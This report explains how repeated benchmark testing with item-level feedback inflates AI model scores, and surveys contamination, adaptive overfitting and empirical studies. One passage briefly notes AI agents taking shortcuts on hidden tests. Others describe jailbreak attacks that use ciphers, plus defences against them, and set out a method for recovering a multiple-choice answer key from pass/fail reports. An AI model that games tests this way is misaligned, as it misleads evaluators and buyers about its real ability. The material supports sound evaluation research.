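# Overfitting to an AI benchmark under repeated testing: what item-level feedback does to scores, and how to run and check a test that developers take many times

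## What a benchmark score claims, and why reusing the test can break the claim

A benchmark is a standard test for AI models, made up of a fixed set of items. An item is one question, prompt or task together with the rule for grading the answer. An evaluator owns the items and runs the test, and a developer builds the model and wants a good result. The result is usually an aggregate score, which is one number for the whole test or one for each category of item. People use these scores to judge how a model will do on similar items outside the test. If a model passes 70% of 1,000 questions about drug interactions, a hospital cares about how it will probably handle the next such question, which is not among the thousand.

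The hospital wants to know the true score, which is the score the model would get on the whole population of tasks that the items came from. Nobody can observe it directly. Zhang, Lipton and colleagues (2021), in *Dive into Deep Learning*, compare it to the average height of a large population, which one can only estimate from a sample. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, uses "benchmark accuracy" for performance on the fixed questions and "generalized accuracy" for the true score, meaning performance on the wider universe of similar questions. According to NIST's *New Report*, the agency's announcement of that work, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because a claim about generalized accuracy has to allow for chance in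 which questions ended up in the test.

That luck is sampling error, and its typical size, the standard error, is √(p(1 − p)/n) for a model with true score p on a test of n items. A model that passes 700 of 1,000 items has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 67% to 73%. Halving the error takes four times as many items. Zhang and colleagues calculate that being 95% confident of landing within one percentage point of the true score takes about 10,000 items by the usual approximation, or about 15,000 by an inequality that holds exactly for finite samples.

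### Why the first score is fair and later ones may not be

This arithmetic assumes that the developer chose the model without using any information about the items. Each item is then a random draw, independent of the model, so the model's chance of passing it equals the true score, and the share of items it passes equals that score on average. This holds however the developer built the model and whether or not anyone understands it. The evaluator can even write the items before the model exists, as long as nothing about them influences the model. Evaluators hide items to protect this independence.

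Testing several models on the same items does limited damage if the developer chose the models in advance. A developer who computes 95% intervals for twenty models should expect about one interval to miss the model's true score, and the best of the twenty will tend to look better than it is. But the problem grows slowly with the number of models. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, give the largest error across k such models as on the order of √(log k / n), where n is the number of test items.

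The trouble starts when results from one round shape the model in the next. In *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019), the loop appears as a formula:

H(t+1) = U( H(t), g(H(t), D) )

Here H(t) is the model at round t, D is the set of test items, g is the feedback the evaluator returns, and U is what the developer does with that feedback. If g returns nothing informative, the next model does not depend on the items, and the argument for fairness still holds. Otherwise H(t+1) depends partly on D. Although the items are the same and may still be secret, they are no longer a random draw with respect to this model. Hardt and Recht trace this problem to a 1973 textbook by Richard Duda and Peter Hart, who called it "training on the testing data" and observed that it often goes unnoticed until someone collects new samples.

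Hardt and Recht estimate how large the error can get by counting the models a developer could arrive at. If the evaluator returns only the score, a test of n items has n + 1 possible results, so each round can lead the developer to up to n + 1 different next models, and k rounds can lead to up to (n + 1)^k. A guarantee that holds whatever the scores turn out to be has to cover all of these models. The worst-case error is then of the order of √(k/n), compared with √(log k / n) for a list of k models fixed in advance, as *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) also sets out. With 1,000 items and 50 models, and leaving out constants, the error is about 22 points when the developer adapts to the scores and 6 points when the list is fixed.

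These are worst cases, and a developer approaches them only by acting like an attacker who mines the scores for information. Ordinary development may do far less harm. Still, *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), an early work on the problem, starts from the warning that repeated adaptive use can easily overfit a hidden test set. Whether the harm is large or small, the guarantee that made the first score trustworthy no longer holds after such reuse.

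An evaluator could restore the claim by drawing fresh items for every round. The 2019 work on ease.ml/meter treats this as the baseline. To be 95% sure of staying within three points of the true score, an evaluator needs about 2,000 items for one model and about 33,000 in total for ten successive models. Few evaluators can write that many good items, so they reuse tests.

### How much each level of feedback reveals

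In the formula, g contains everything the evaluator controls. One can measure g in bits. One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and a reply that could take N different values carries at most log2(N) bits. The table applies this measure to feedback on a 1,000-item test, from least to most revealing.

| Feedback | What the developer learns | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail overall | Whether the model cleared a threshold | 1 bit |
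| One score | How many items the model passed | log2(1,001), about 10 bits |
| Category scores | How many it passed in each category | About 67 bits, for ten categories of 100 items |
| Item-by-item pass and fail | Which items it passed | 1,000 bits |
| Item text | The above, and what the items ask | 1,000 bits plus the text |
| Item text with answers | The above, and what the grader accepts | 1,000 bits plus the text and the answer key |

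These figures are upper limits. A developer who already expects a score near 70% learns only about 6 bits from the exact score. But the limits add up over rounds, so a hundred single scores can give as much information as one item-by-item report.

The step from category scores to item-by-item results matters most for the guarantee. In Hardt and Recht's counting argument, the error bound depends on the number of bits in the reply (the logarithm of the number of possible replies) divided by the number of items. On a 1,000-item test, one score contains about 10 bits, but one item-by-item report contains 1,000, which makes the bound too wide to exclude anything. The next model's score on those items may still be accurate, but the argument no longer guarantees it.

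Bits do not measure how easy the information is to use. A developer who has never seen the items would find a list of failed item numbers hard to exploit, but could add a single failed item, with its text and answer, straight to the training data. Everything from item-by-item results downwards in the table is instance-level feedback, which identifies particular items by their text, answers or results. General-case feedback describes a kind of failure and how often it occurs, without showing any example from the test. For instance, an evaluator can tell a developer that the model fails about 40% of the questions that require converting units. This directs the developer towards the population of tasks, where an improvement would be real.

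### A worked example

Suppose that after the model passes 700 of 1,000 items, the evaluator sends the developer the 300 it failed, with the correct answers. The developer trains the model until it has memorised 240 of those answers. The training teaches it nothing else and doesn't damage any ability it already had.

On the retest, the model passes the original 700 items and the 240 it has memorised, for a score of 94%. The evaluator then writes 1,000 fresh items of the same kind, and the model scores about 70% on them, as it would have before memorising the 240. The rise on the old items is overfitting to the test, meaning a rise in the test score without a matching rise in the true score. The score gap is the score on reused or disclosed items minus the score on fresh items of the same kind, which here is about 24 points.

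The usual error bar does not reveal the problem. Computed from the retest alone, the 95% interval runs from about 92.5% to 95.5%, which misses the true score by more than 20 points. It is also narrower than the interval around the uninflated 70%, because the formula gives smaller errors near the top of the scale. The 700 items that the developer never saw do not reveal the problem either. The model passed all of them the first time, which is why the evaluator did not send them, and it passes them all again.

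The developer could also have reached 94% by studying the 300 failures, finding a few general weaknesses and fixing them. In that case, the score on fresh items would also have been close to 94%. The retest score is the same in both cases, so a reader cannot tell from it which one happened.

### Contamination, adaptive overfitting and saturation

The memorised answers are a case of contamination, the presence of test items or close copies of them in a model's training data. Here the developer added them on purpose, but contamination is perhaps more often accidental. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* that models are trained on more and more of the internet, which may include items that the evaluator believed were held out. Contamination can therefore make even a model's first score misleading, before the developer has received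 any feedback from the test.

Adaptive overfitting occurs when a developer uses earlier results on a test to choose later models, which requires feedback but no access to the test items. Suppose a developer trains 50 versions of a model, all with a true score of 70%, submits each to the 1,000-item test and keeps the best. If the versions' scores vary independently by chance, the winner would average about 73% on the test but 70% on fresh items. The real effect would be smaller, because versions of one model tend to fail the same items. Searching the training data for test items would not reveal the problem, because the data contains none.

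Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest level observed on it. Saturation describes the scores without identifying their cause. If the test is valid and the models have mastered the task, scores should bunch near the ceiling. Developers can also overfit to a test while its scores are far below the ceiling, as in the example of the 50 versions. Some plateaus come from flaws in the test itself. Akhtar and colleagues cite SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark in which OpenAI found grading tests that reject correct solutions.

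Akhtar and colleagues found high or very high saturation in 29 of the 60 language-model benchmarks they studied, but that count depends on how they measured saturation. Their index compares the gap between the first and fifth models with the gap's standard error. To keep a few very large benchmarks from dominating, they computed that error as if each test had only the square root of its actual number of items. A 1,000-item test on which the leader scores 92% and the fifth model 88% therefore counts as highly saturated, although the gap is about three standard errors by the ordinary formula. When they used the full number of items instead, the ranking of benchmarks changed little, but only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same one of five saturation bands.

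The count is also weak evidence about overfitting. The share of saturated benchmarks rises from 43% among those less than two years old to 55% among those more than five years old, but the trend is not statistically significant. Repeated optimisation against the same items and genuine progress would both produce that pattern, and Akhtar and colleagues say that their analysis does not identify the cause.

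### What hangs on the score

A 24-point gap in benchmark scores can affect decisions outside research. Akhtar and colleagues describe benchmarks as guiding deployment decisions and informing policy and regulation, and NIST addresses its statistical guidance to buyers of AI systems as well as to those who build and test them. Suppose a company, a purchaser or a regulator requires a score of 90%. The model in the worked example fails on Monday and passes after the retest, even though it works no differently for its users.

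Evaluators cannot simply stop giving feedback, because developers need test results to improve their models. Under the road map that NIST (2026) published in July, its AI Technology Evaluation programme aims to help developers while reducing the risk of contamination. Volunteers submit models for testing on data they cannot see, and the programme offers common metrics and scoring.

Safety tests are at least as vulnerable to overfitting as capability tests. Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 170 test for risks that somebody has already defined, typically with fixed triggers such as a set list of adversarial prompts, and 166 rely mainly or wholly on pass-or-fail rates. A model can easily memorise a fixed list. Suppose the 1,000 items are harmful requests and the model passes an item by refusing. The evaluator discloses the 300 requests with which the model complied,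 and the developer trains it to refuse 240 of them. The measured failure rate drops from 30% to 6%, but the model still complies with 30% of harmful requests that are not on the list. Buyers will probably notice within weeks that an overrated coding assistant disappoints, but an overrated safety score may go unnoticed until someone suffers the harm that the test was meant to prevent.

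## How developers turn item-level feedback into a higher score

### Getting the answer key from pass and fail

To train a model on the items it failed, a developer needs the right answers. On a multiple-choice test, the developer can work them out from reports of which items passed, even if the evaluator withholds the answers. Suppose each item has four options. The developer submits A for every item, then B, then C. Each report shows which items have that letter as their answer, and any item that failed all three times must have D. A fourth submission using these answers scores 100%. With m options per item, m − 1 submissions are always enough to find every answer, however long the test is, because each submission tests one option on every item.

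A developer can make this less obvious by starting from honest answers. The model in the earlier example passed 700 of 1,000 items, so its developer knows 700 answers and has ruled out one option on each of the other 300. On the second attempt, guessing among the three remaining options should get about 100 more right. A third attempt should add about another 100, and the last 100 answers follow by elimination. The four scores are roughly 70%, 80%, 90% and 100%, and an evaluator who looked only at the totals might mistake them for steady progress.

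A developer can use the answer key only by matching each answer to its question. Developers who download the questions and upload answers can do this immediately. When the evaluator runs the model privately, a developer can still submit a model that always answers B, but gets only a list of letters by item number. The next model can't use that list unless it can tell which item it is looking at.

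Correct answers to open-ended items are harder to find because there is no short list of options to eliminate. Pass-or-fail results still help, because each pass confirms an answer. A developer can have the model write fifty solutions to a failed programming problem, submit them one per round, and train on any that pass. The number of rounds needed depends on how often the model writes a correct solution on its own.

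### Training on the items and on reworded copies

Once a developer has the questions and answers, the crudest way to raise the score is to fine-tune the model on them, which means continuing its training on that small set of examples. This adjusts the model's weights until the recorded answers become the most probable ones. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned small open models on three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects), GSM8K (school arithmetic problems) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). They trained some copies on the test items and others on versions that a strong language model had reworded until a standard search for shared runs of words no longer matched them to the originals. The table gives the results, in percent, for models with 13 billion parameters.

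| Benchmark | Before | After training on the test items | After training on reworded items |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 54.8 | 100 | 85.9 |
| GSM8K | 28.7 | 100 | 95.3 |
| HumanEval | 36.0 | 100 | 81.1 |

GPT-4, a far larger model, scored 67.0 on HumanEval at the time. Training on translated test items also raised scores, though by less. The smaller model scored 80.9 on the English MMLU test after training on its items in Chinese, and 48.2 on HumanEval's original Python tasks after training on solutions in C.

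Those numbers show how far training on copies can inflate a score. Yang and colleagues couldn't tell what else the models learned, because they trained on copies of the whole test and had no untouched items for comparison. Two experiments from 2026 examined that question.

In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) fine-tuned four models from different families on 100 GSM8K items in their published wording, repeating each run with four random seeds. Compared with held-back items, accuracy rose by 25 points on the published wording and by 19 points on paraphrases the models had never seen. The paraphrases kept each item's numbers and answer, so a model that had learned the item could still get them right. About three-quarters of the gain therefore came from learning the item rather than its wording, although the 95% interval for that share is wide, from 50% to 113%. Rewording disclosed items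 and putting them back in the test probably removes only a small part of the inflation.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, studied how much training on some of a benchmark's items raises scores on the rest. They used MuSR (reasoning about short stories), ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) and MBPP (basic programming). They split each benchmark in half, trained the open model Olmo 3 on copies of one half, and scored it on both halves. Some copies were exact, and others were "semantic duplicates", which pose the same underlying problem in different words.

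| Benchmark and training copies | Gain on trained half | Gain on untouched half |
|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact or semantic | About 20 points | About 20 points |
| ZebraLogic, exact | 11.5 points | 6.5 points |
| MBPP, exact | 17 points | 9 points |
| MBPP, semantic | 2 points | 7 points |

The MuSR result is a problem for anyone who relies on fresh items to expose overfitting. The model gained about as much on the untouched half as on the trained half, so the score gap is about zero. Because both halves come from the same population of items, the model's true score rose by definition. But it did no better than before on TrueDetective, a separate set of mystery stories. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalization, meaning that the gain extends to the rest of the benchmark but not beyond it.

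The evidence that the improvement stops there, and does not carry over to other tests, is weaker than the evidence that it gets that far. Olmo 3 scores 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing gives about 24%, so that test may be too hard to show a real improvement. The comparison test for the logic puzzles consists of science questions, which are very different. The training copies also included worked solutions by a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and better solutions produced larger gains, so some of the improvement may come from imitating the stronger model's reasoning. Topic alone doesn't explain the improvement, because training on the non-duplicate texts most similar to MuSR items barely changed the score.

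Developers can easily train on reworded copies of test items by accident, whereas training on items that an evaluator has just disclosed takes intent or at least carelessness. Yang and colleagues found reworded versions of 12.8% of HumanEval in a training set that GPT-3.5 had generated. A developer who asks a language model for a thousand questions resembling 300 items its model failed will probably get many close copies of those items. Spiesberger and colleagues searched Olmo 3's training data and found semantic duplicates of every MBPP item and of 76% of the items in CodeForces, a set of competition programming problems. They tried the cleaning methods that developers have published, and none removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates on its own. Even at the rate they estimated for ordinary training data, four items in 10,000, semantic duplicates raised scores on untouched MuSR items by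 10 to 11 points.

A developer can search for such copies by meaning as well as by wording. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared each of its 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for exact matches, near-duplicates and tasks with the same content. This check requires the text of the test, so a developer can run it against public benchmarks, but only the evaluator could run it against a secret test.

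### Patching failures one at a time

A developer can also change the software around the model instead of its weights. They can add a filter that blocks prompts matching a pattern, add a rule to the system prompt (a standing instruction that the model receives before every conversation), or write a special case that returns a stored answer to a recognised question. With 240 such patches, the developer in the earlier example could go from 70% to 94%.

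A patch affects only the requests that trigger it. Suppose the model complied with a request to forge a prescription for a named painkiller. A filter on the drug's name would block that request, but it would also block pharmacists' ordinary questions about the drug and let through the same request for another drug. A system prompt instruction to refuse help with forged prescriptions would cover other drugs too, provided that the model follows it. Engineers can patch individual failures like this without having the test in mind, since most people work through a list of bug reports the same way.

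Automating patches does not necessarily make them work against new kinds of failure. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) describes a detector for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do something harmful it would normally refuse. The developers kept retraining the detector on jailbreaks they had observed, then tried it on 2,800 prompts from two automated attack methods that were new to it. A second system, which checked whether suspicious text could make a model answer requests already known to be harmful, caught four times as many of these prompts. The retrained detector had presumably learned what earlier attacks looked like, while the second system tested for the effect that all jailbreaks share. Even so, the second system caught fewer of these prompts than of standard jailbreaks.

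### Preparing for the kind of question the test asks

Developers can raise a score considerably without training on any test item or copy of one. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) compared 56 base models, which are trained to predict text but not yet tuned for conversation. At equal amounts of training computation, models from after November 2023 scored on average 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than earlier ones. The researchers then fine-tuned all 56 on the same practice material, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and about 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. The older models gained far more, and the newer models' lead became small and statistically insignificant.

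A second experiment helps to rule out leaked items as the explanation. Two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, usually score a model by which of several completions it gives the highest probability. The newer models had no clear lead in that form. When the researchers rewrote the same items as lettered multiple-choice questions, the newer models led by roughly as much as on MMLU. When MMLU was scored by completions, the newer models had no significant lead there either. Memorised items would probably have helped in both forms. The newer models were better at answering lettered questions, which is a real skill, but their higher scores would mislead someone who reads MMLU as a measure of knowledge.

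Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues say that training on the test task "is not a malpractice", and they doubt that anyone could forbid it. Much of this training is indirect. For example, they note that the developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their training data through extensive trials judged by benchmark scores.

Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, got a similar result on maths with almost no answers. They first used reinforcement learning to train each model on a single problem with a known answer. Then they had the model answer the test questions repeatedly and rewarded answers that matched its own most common answer. In published results, specially tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B had scored an average of 27 points higher than the base model. That lead almost disappeared after all the models went through the procedure.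 One tuned model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a much stronger model, kept its advantage.

Wang and Heckel conclude that most of the 27 points reflected familiarity with the task. That seems likely, though practising on maths questions may also teach a base model some maths, and the experiment doesn't fully separate the two effects. They also trained models on half of a 500-problem test, and the models did almost as well on the other half. So an evaluator who discloses questions, but not answers or results, still gives developers useful training material, and the improvement may well carry over to other items of the same kind.

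Fine-tuning of this sort seems to raise scores almost entirely on the kinds of task that the training data covers. *LLM-as-Jev* (2026) reports this pattern in models fine-tuned to choose among fixed options. A very small model improved from 22.2% to 60.5% at sorting bank customers' messages into categories, largely because it learned to answer in the required form. Scores on general-knowledge tests that the training data left out hardly changed, however much data the researchers used.

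### Choosing data by which failures it fixes

The most innocent way to raise the score is to use the list of failures only as a guide. The developer trains several versions of a model on different mixtures of data, checks which of the 300 failed items each version now passes, and keeps the mixture that fixes the most. This can cause adaptive overfitting even though the training data contains no test items. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which concerns AI agents that take shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, lists repeated queries to one hidden test as a separate way for information to leak, alongside shared data and near-duplicates.

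How much such a change helps beyond the test depends on why the chosen mixture did better. If the model had been bad at unit conversion and the mixture contained more practice in it, the improvement should hold for items outside the test. Part of the apparent gain will usually be luck, because the developer chose the best of many versions, and a list of failures makes the luck harder to see. Suppose the test has 100 borderline items that any version of the model passes half the time. The first version fails about 50 of them. A new version that is no better will pass about 25 of those 50 and fail about 25 that the first version passed. A developer who checks only the old failures will see about 25 improvements and miss the losses that cancel them out.

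No one in this process needs to intend anything beyond improving the model. Developers still have a reason to concentrate on what the test covers, and Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Strategic Evaluation*, describe that reason in a formal model. Their evaluator knows only some of the tasks that matter to society. If the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks, the developer's best response is to specialise in those, even if no item ever leaks. If the evaluator draws tasks at random, the developer has to prepare more broadly, but learns a little more about the draw in each round. After t rounds of k tasks each, society's loss from the developer's specialisation is at most

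4B · kt / (kt + |F|)

where |F| is the number of tasks that matter and B is the largest difference that any two models can show on one task.

The formula gives only an upper limit on the loss, so it doesn't prove that the loss grows with each round. It also assumes that the developer knows every relevant task and starts with an accurate idea of how much each one matters. The loss can never exceed B, so the limit is informative only while kt is less than a third of |F|. With 900 relevant tasks and 20 disclosed per round, it stops being informative after 15 rounds.

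### When one failure leads to a general repair

Safety work provides the best evidence against a rule that evaluators should never show a developer a specific failure. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how well a developer could block six kinds of jailbreak after seeing one successful example of each. A language model read each example and wrote up to 1,000 new attacks in the same style with different harmful aims. The researchers then fine-tuned a guard model, a classifier that inspects each prompt before the main model answers it, on those attacks and harmless prompts.

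The success rate fell by a factor of more than 240 on new attacks of the same six kinds, and by a factor of more than 15 on variants the guard had not seen. The variants differed in substance from the examples. For instance, one kind of attack hid requests in a Caesar cipher or number codes, and its unseen variant used Morse code. The harmful requests also differed between training and testing. The guard's refusals of harmless prompts rose only slightly.

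In the same experiment, Peng and colleagues tested a narrower fix by having a language model write text-matching filters from the same examples and generated attacks. With one example of each kind of attack, the filters cut the success of new attacks of those kinds by a factor of more than 15, but they lost much more of their effect on unseen variants than the guard did. The generated attacks made the guard much more effective. Without them, attacks on the guarded models succeeded 12% of the time across seen and unseen variants, compared with about 1.3% with the full set.

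However, every unseen variant belonged to a kind of attack that the developers had already met. The detector in *JailbreaksOverTime* faced new kinds and did badly, but a more recent defence did well on a harder version of the problem. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) selects and rescales a few of a model's attention heads, the internal parts that control which earlier words affect the next one. One version, trained only on plainly worded harmful requests with no jailbreaks, rejected 96.4% of attacks on average, against 96.6% for the version trained on plain requests and two families of jailbreak. Versions trained on only one of those two families did slightly better than either. All of them wrongly refused about 10 to 11% of prompts in a test of excessive caution, so the narrowly trained versions did not achieve their results by refusing much more than the full version.

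The choice of examples can make a large difference. *Beyond Surface-Level Detection* (2025) reports on a defence that teaches a model to recognise the operations attackers use to build jailbreaks. Training on operations from the attack methods ReNeLLM and CodeAttack protected well against unfamiliar attacks, but training on operations from PAIR and FlipAttack helped much less. The researchers suggest that the difference depends on a deeper similarity of meaning between the attacks, though they inferred this from the results and did not test it separately.

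Repairs outside safety also carry over to only some related tasks. In *I Spy With My Model's Eye* (2025), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o to find a particular digit among similar ones in an image. They trained it on pictures with up to 49 distracting digits, and it also improved on pictures with 50 to 99. It did not improve at all on a visual search task where the digits differed in both colour and shape and the model had to combine the two.

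### What makes a repair general

How well a repair generalizes seems to depend on how broad the change is and whether the failures share a cause. Peng and colleagues' guard and filters started from the same six examples, so the difference in their results comes from the changes themselves. The guard could learn what disguised requests have in common, while the filters could only match strings. Generating many attacks from one example made the change even broader, because the guard could no longer succeed by memorizing the original.

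Varied training can't help when the failures have nothing in common. Suppose 40 of the 300 failed questions about drug interactions come from one mistake, such as confusing milligrams with micrograms. Varied practice with dosages could fix all 40, along with a similar share of failures outside the test. Suppose another 40 come from 40 separate facts that the model never learned. Teaching it those facts fixes only those 40 questions, even if the developer writes a hundred versions of each. The flat knowledge scores in *LLM-as-Jev* suggest that more fine-tuning on other material wouldn't supply the missing facts either. When a test covers scattered facts, it is therefore easier to fix the failed questions than to use them to improve the model more broadly, whatever the developer intends.

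One failed item rarely shows which case applies. The method of a Morse code jailbreak is obvious, which is partly why one example was enough for Peng and colleagues. But a wrong answer about a drug could come from a missing fact, an arithmetic error or a misread question. The developer has to write new questions that separate these causes and see which ones the model fails. These questions can come from the developer's own practice set, so the diagnosis needs few live items. Statistical tests on fresh items can then check whether the repair works beyond the items used in the diagnosis.

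## How much overfitting has been measured

### Two rebuilt image tests

To measure the score gap, researchers need fresh items of the same kind as the old ones. The best-known attempt to make them was in image classification, in which a model picks the label that fits a picture. By 2019 researchers had competed for almost ten years on two tests, CIFAR-10, with 10 possible labels, and ImageNet, with 1,000. They commonly tuned their models on the test pictures. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues returned to the original picture sources, repeated the labelling procedure as closely as they could, and built new tests of 2,000 pictures for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. The table gives some of their results, in percent.

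| Test | Model | Original test | New test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Top model | 98.4 | 95.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features, an older method | 85.6 | 73.1 |
| ImageNet | Top model on the original test | 82.9 | 72.2 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet, an early neural network | 56.5 | 44.0 |

The models did worse on the new pictures, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. That looks like heavy overfitting. But adaptive overfitting should have hurt the later models most, because their developers had more earlier results to learn from, and those models tended to lose least. The ranking hardly changed. Straight lines fit the results well:

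CIFAR-10: new score = 1.69 × old score − 72.7

ImageNet: new score = 1.11 × old score − 20.2

Since both slopes are above 1, a model that led by one point on the old test led by more than one point on the new test.

Recht and colleagues concluded that their new pictures were slightly harder, despite their efforts to match the old ones. They had paid workers to say which candidate pictures showed a given object. When they built a test from the pictures that most workers accepted, models scored about 2 points higher on average than on the original ImageNet test. When they tried to match the original test's acceptance rates, models scored about 12 points lower. They had checked the labels in both new tests by hand, so the difference between their scores came from which correctly labelled pictures they chose.

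Harder pictures can also explain the slopes. Recht and colleagues sketch a model in which each picture has a difficulty and each classifier has a skill s. The share of pictures that the classifier gets right is

Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

where μ and σ are the mean and spread of the difficulties and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the new pictures are harder by enough to lower the quantity in brackets by 0.5. A classifier that scored 95% falls to about 87%, and one that scored 85% falls to about 70%. The slope between them is 1.7, almost the figure for CIFAR-10, and nobody has overfitted.

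By the same reasoning, a slope above 1 can't rule out a little overfitting. If AlexNet's drop in accuracy shows how much harder the new ImageNet pictures were, an equal shift would take the top model from 82.9% to about 74%, but it scored 72.2%. The difference of about 1.5 points could be due to chance, an uneven change in difficulty or adaptive overfitting. Recht and colleagues add that they could not have detected overfitting that lowered every model's accuracy by about the same amount.

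### Kaggle's random split

Splitting one set of items at random avoids the problem of matching difficulty. Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, does this in most of its contests. Competitors download all the test items without the answers and upload their predictions. Kaggle scores each submission on a public part and a private part, but shows only the public score until the competition ends. The private scores then decide the winner. The difference between the two scores directly estimates adaptive overfitting.

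Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, examined 120 classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. They looked most closely at the 34 scored on plain accuracy. In all but one of these, the public and private scores rose together. Among the top tenth of submissions, where overfitting should be worst, the gap between the two scores was typically less than one point. Five competitions had larger average gaps, but one of these had a non-random split, three had fewer than 250 items in one part of the test, and the last had about 4,000 items from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues tentatively suggest a minimum of 10,000 items to protect against adaptive overfitting, which is far more than many language-model benchmarks have.

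A more sensitive analysis did find possible signs of overfitting. The researchers calculated how often gaps of each size would occur if the random split were their only cause. Larger gaps were more common than that, especially among the top submissions and least among each team's first submission, which the team had not yet been able to tune. Slight adaptive overfitting would produce this pattern, but so might the similarity between submissions, which the calculation ignored. In tests this large, even trivial gaps are also statistically significant.

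Individual teams could still lose places by tuning too closely to the public leaderboard. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a contest on Higgs boson data with nearly 2,000 participants. One team adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score, and finished first on the public leaderboard but eighth on the private one. The top ten were close together, so a little overfitting may have been enough to drop the team seven places. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a review of Kaggle's first 15 years, describes the private leaderboard as a safeguard against this kind of tuning.

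### Tuning on the test on purpose

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured the effect in a controlled experiment. In each run, they trained 30 versions of a model with randomly drawn hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as how fast the model learns. They then chose the best version twice, once by its score on a separate validation set and once by its score on the test. The inflation is the difference between the two chosen versions' test scores. They did 30 runs for each of eight models on each of five benchmarks, training 36,000 versions in total. The table shows averages across the eight models for three of the benchmarks.

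| Benchmark | Average inflation | Runs with no inflation |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 points | 48% |
| MNIST-1D (a simplified digit-recognition task) | 1.13 points | 41% |
| MRPC (recognising paraphrases) | 1.28 points | 13% |

The inflation was statistically significant for every model on every benchmark, but usually smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. It barely affected the rankings. The order of the eight models was the same under both methods on three benchmarks, and on the other two a single pair of nearly equal models swapped places. The researchers also ran the chosen CIFAR-10 versions on the new test that Recht and colleagues had built. The versions chosen by test score did no better than the others on it, so their advantage had been specific to the original items.

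Fregonara and colleagues conclude that researchers should be free to tune on the test set if they disclose it. Their evidence supports this for a modest search in which everyone tunes the same way. As they acknowledge, random search is a weak way to exploit a test, because each new setting is chosen without using the earlier results, and a single search does not show what happens when a whole field reuses a test for years.

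They also trained the same models directly on the test items to check how far the scores could rise. This raised the best MNIST-1D model's score to 100%, whereas choosing versions by test score had raised it from 64.6% to 65.6%.

### Why reuse did so little harm

The worst-case formula from the start of this report, √(k/n), allows far larger errors than anyone has found. The most popular of Kaggle's accuracy competitions had 35,247 submissions and 249,344 public items, so the formula gives an error of about 38 percentage points, ignoring constants. Researchers have proposed several reasons why the errors found in practice are so much smaller.

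One thing that limits overfitting is that models tend to get the same items right and wrong. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of pictures, compared with about 62% if their errors had been independent. Luck in the choice of items therefore tends to help or hurt both models together, so a developer who picks the higher scorer gains little from it. By a standard calculation, a test of 50,000 pictures can score about 257,000 models fixed in advance, with 95% confidence that every score is within one point of its true value. Allowing for similarity raises that number of models about fourfold.

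The 2026 tuning experiment fits this explanation, since inflation was lowest on the benchmark where the same version most often scored highest on both sets. The theory is weaker for a developer who adapts to each result, because it then requires the models that the developer might have built to be similar too, and nobody can observe those. Mania and colleagues also leave open whether the similarity extends beyond image classification.

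A second explanation is that a wrong prediction reveals less when an item has many possible labels. With two labels, it shows that the other must be right, but with 1,000 it rules out only one. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* proves that with m equally plausible labels, the worst-case error falls from about √(k/n) to about √(k/(nm)), as long as the number of submissions is small compared with n/m. The researchers then tried to overfit to ImageNet. Their best method used a good model to narrow each picture down to its two most likely labels, and it overfitted by about 3 points after 5,000 scores.

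The number of labels can't be the main reason for the Kaggle results, although having many labels does make an attack harder. Roelofs and colleagues included 55 competitions scored by measures normally used for two-label problems, and most of these also showed little sign of overfitting. In the tuning experiment, inflation was similar on MNIST-1D, which has ten labels, and MRPC, which has two. It was about a tenth as large on CIFAR-10, which also has ten labels. The number of items probably matters more, since CIFAR-10 had by far the most of the three.

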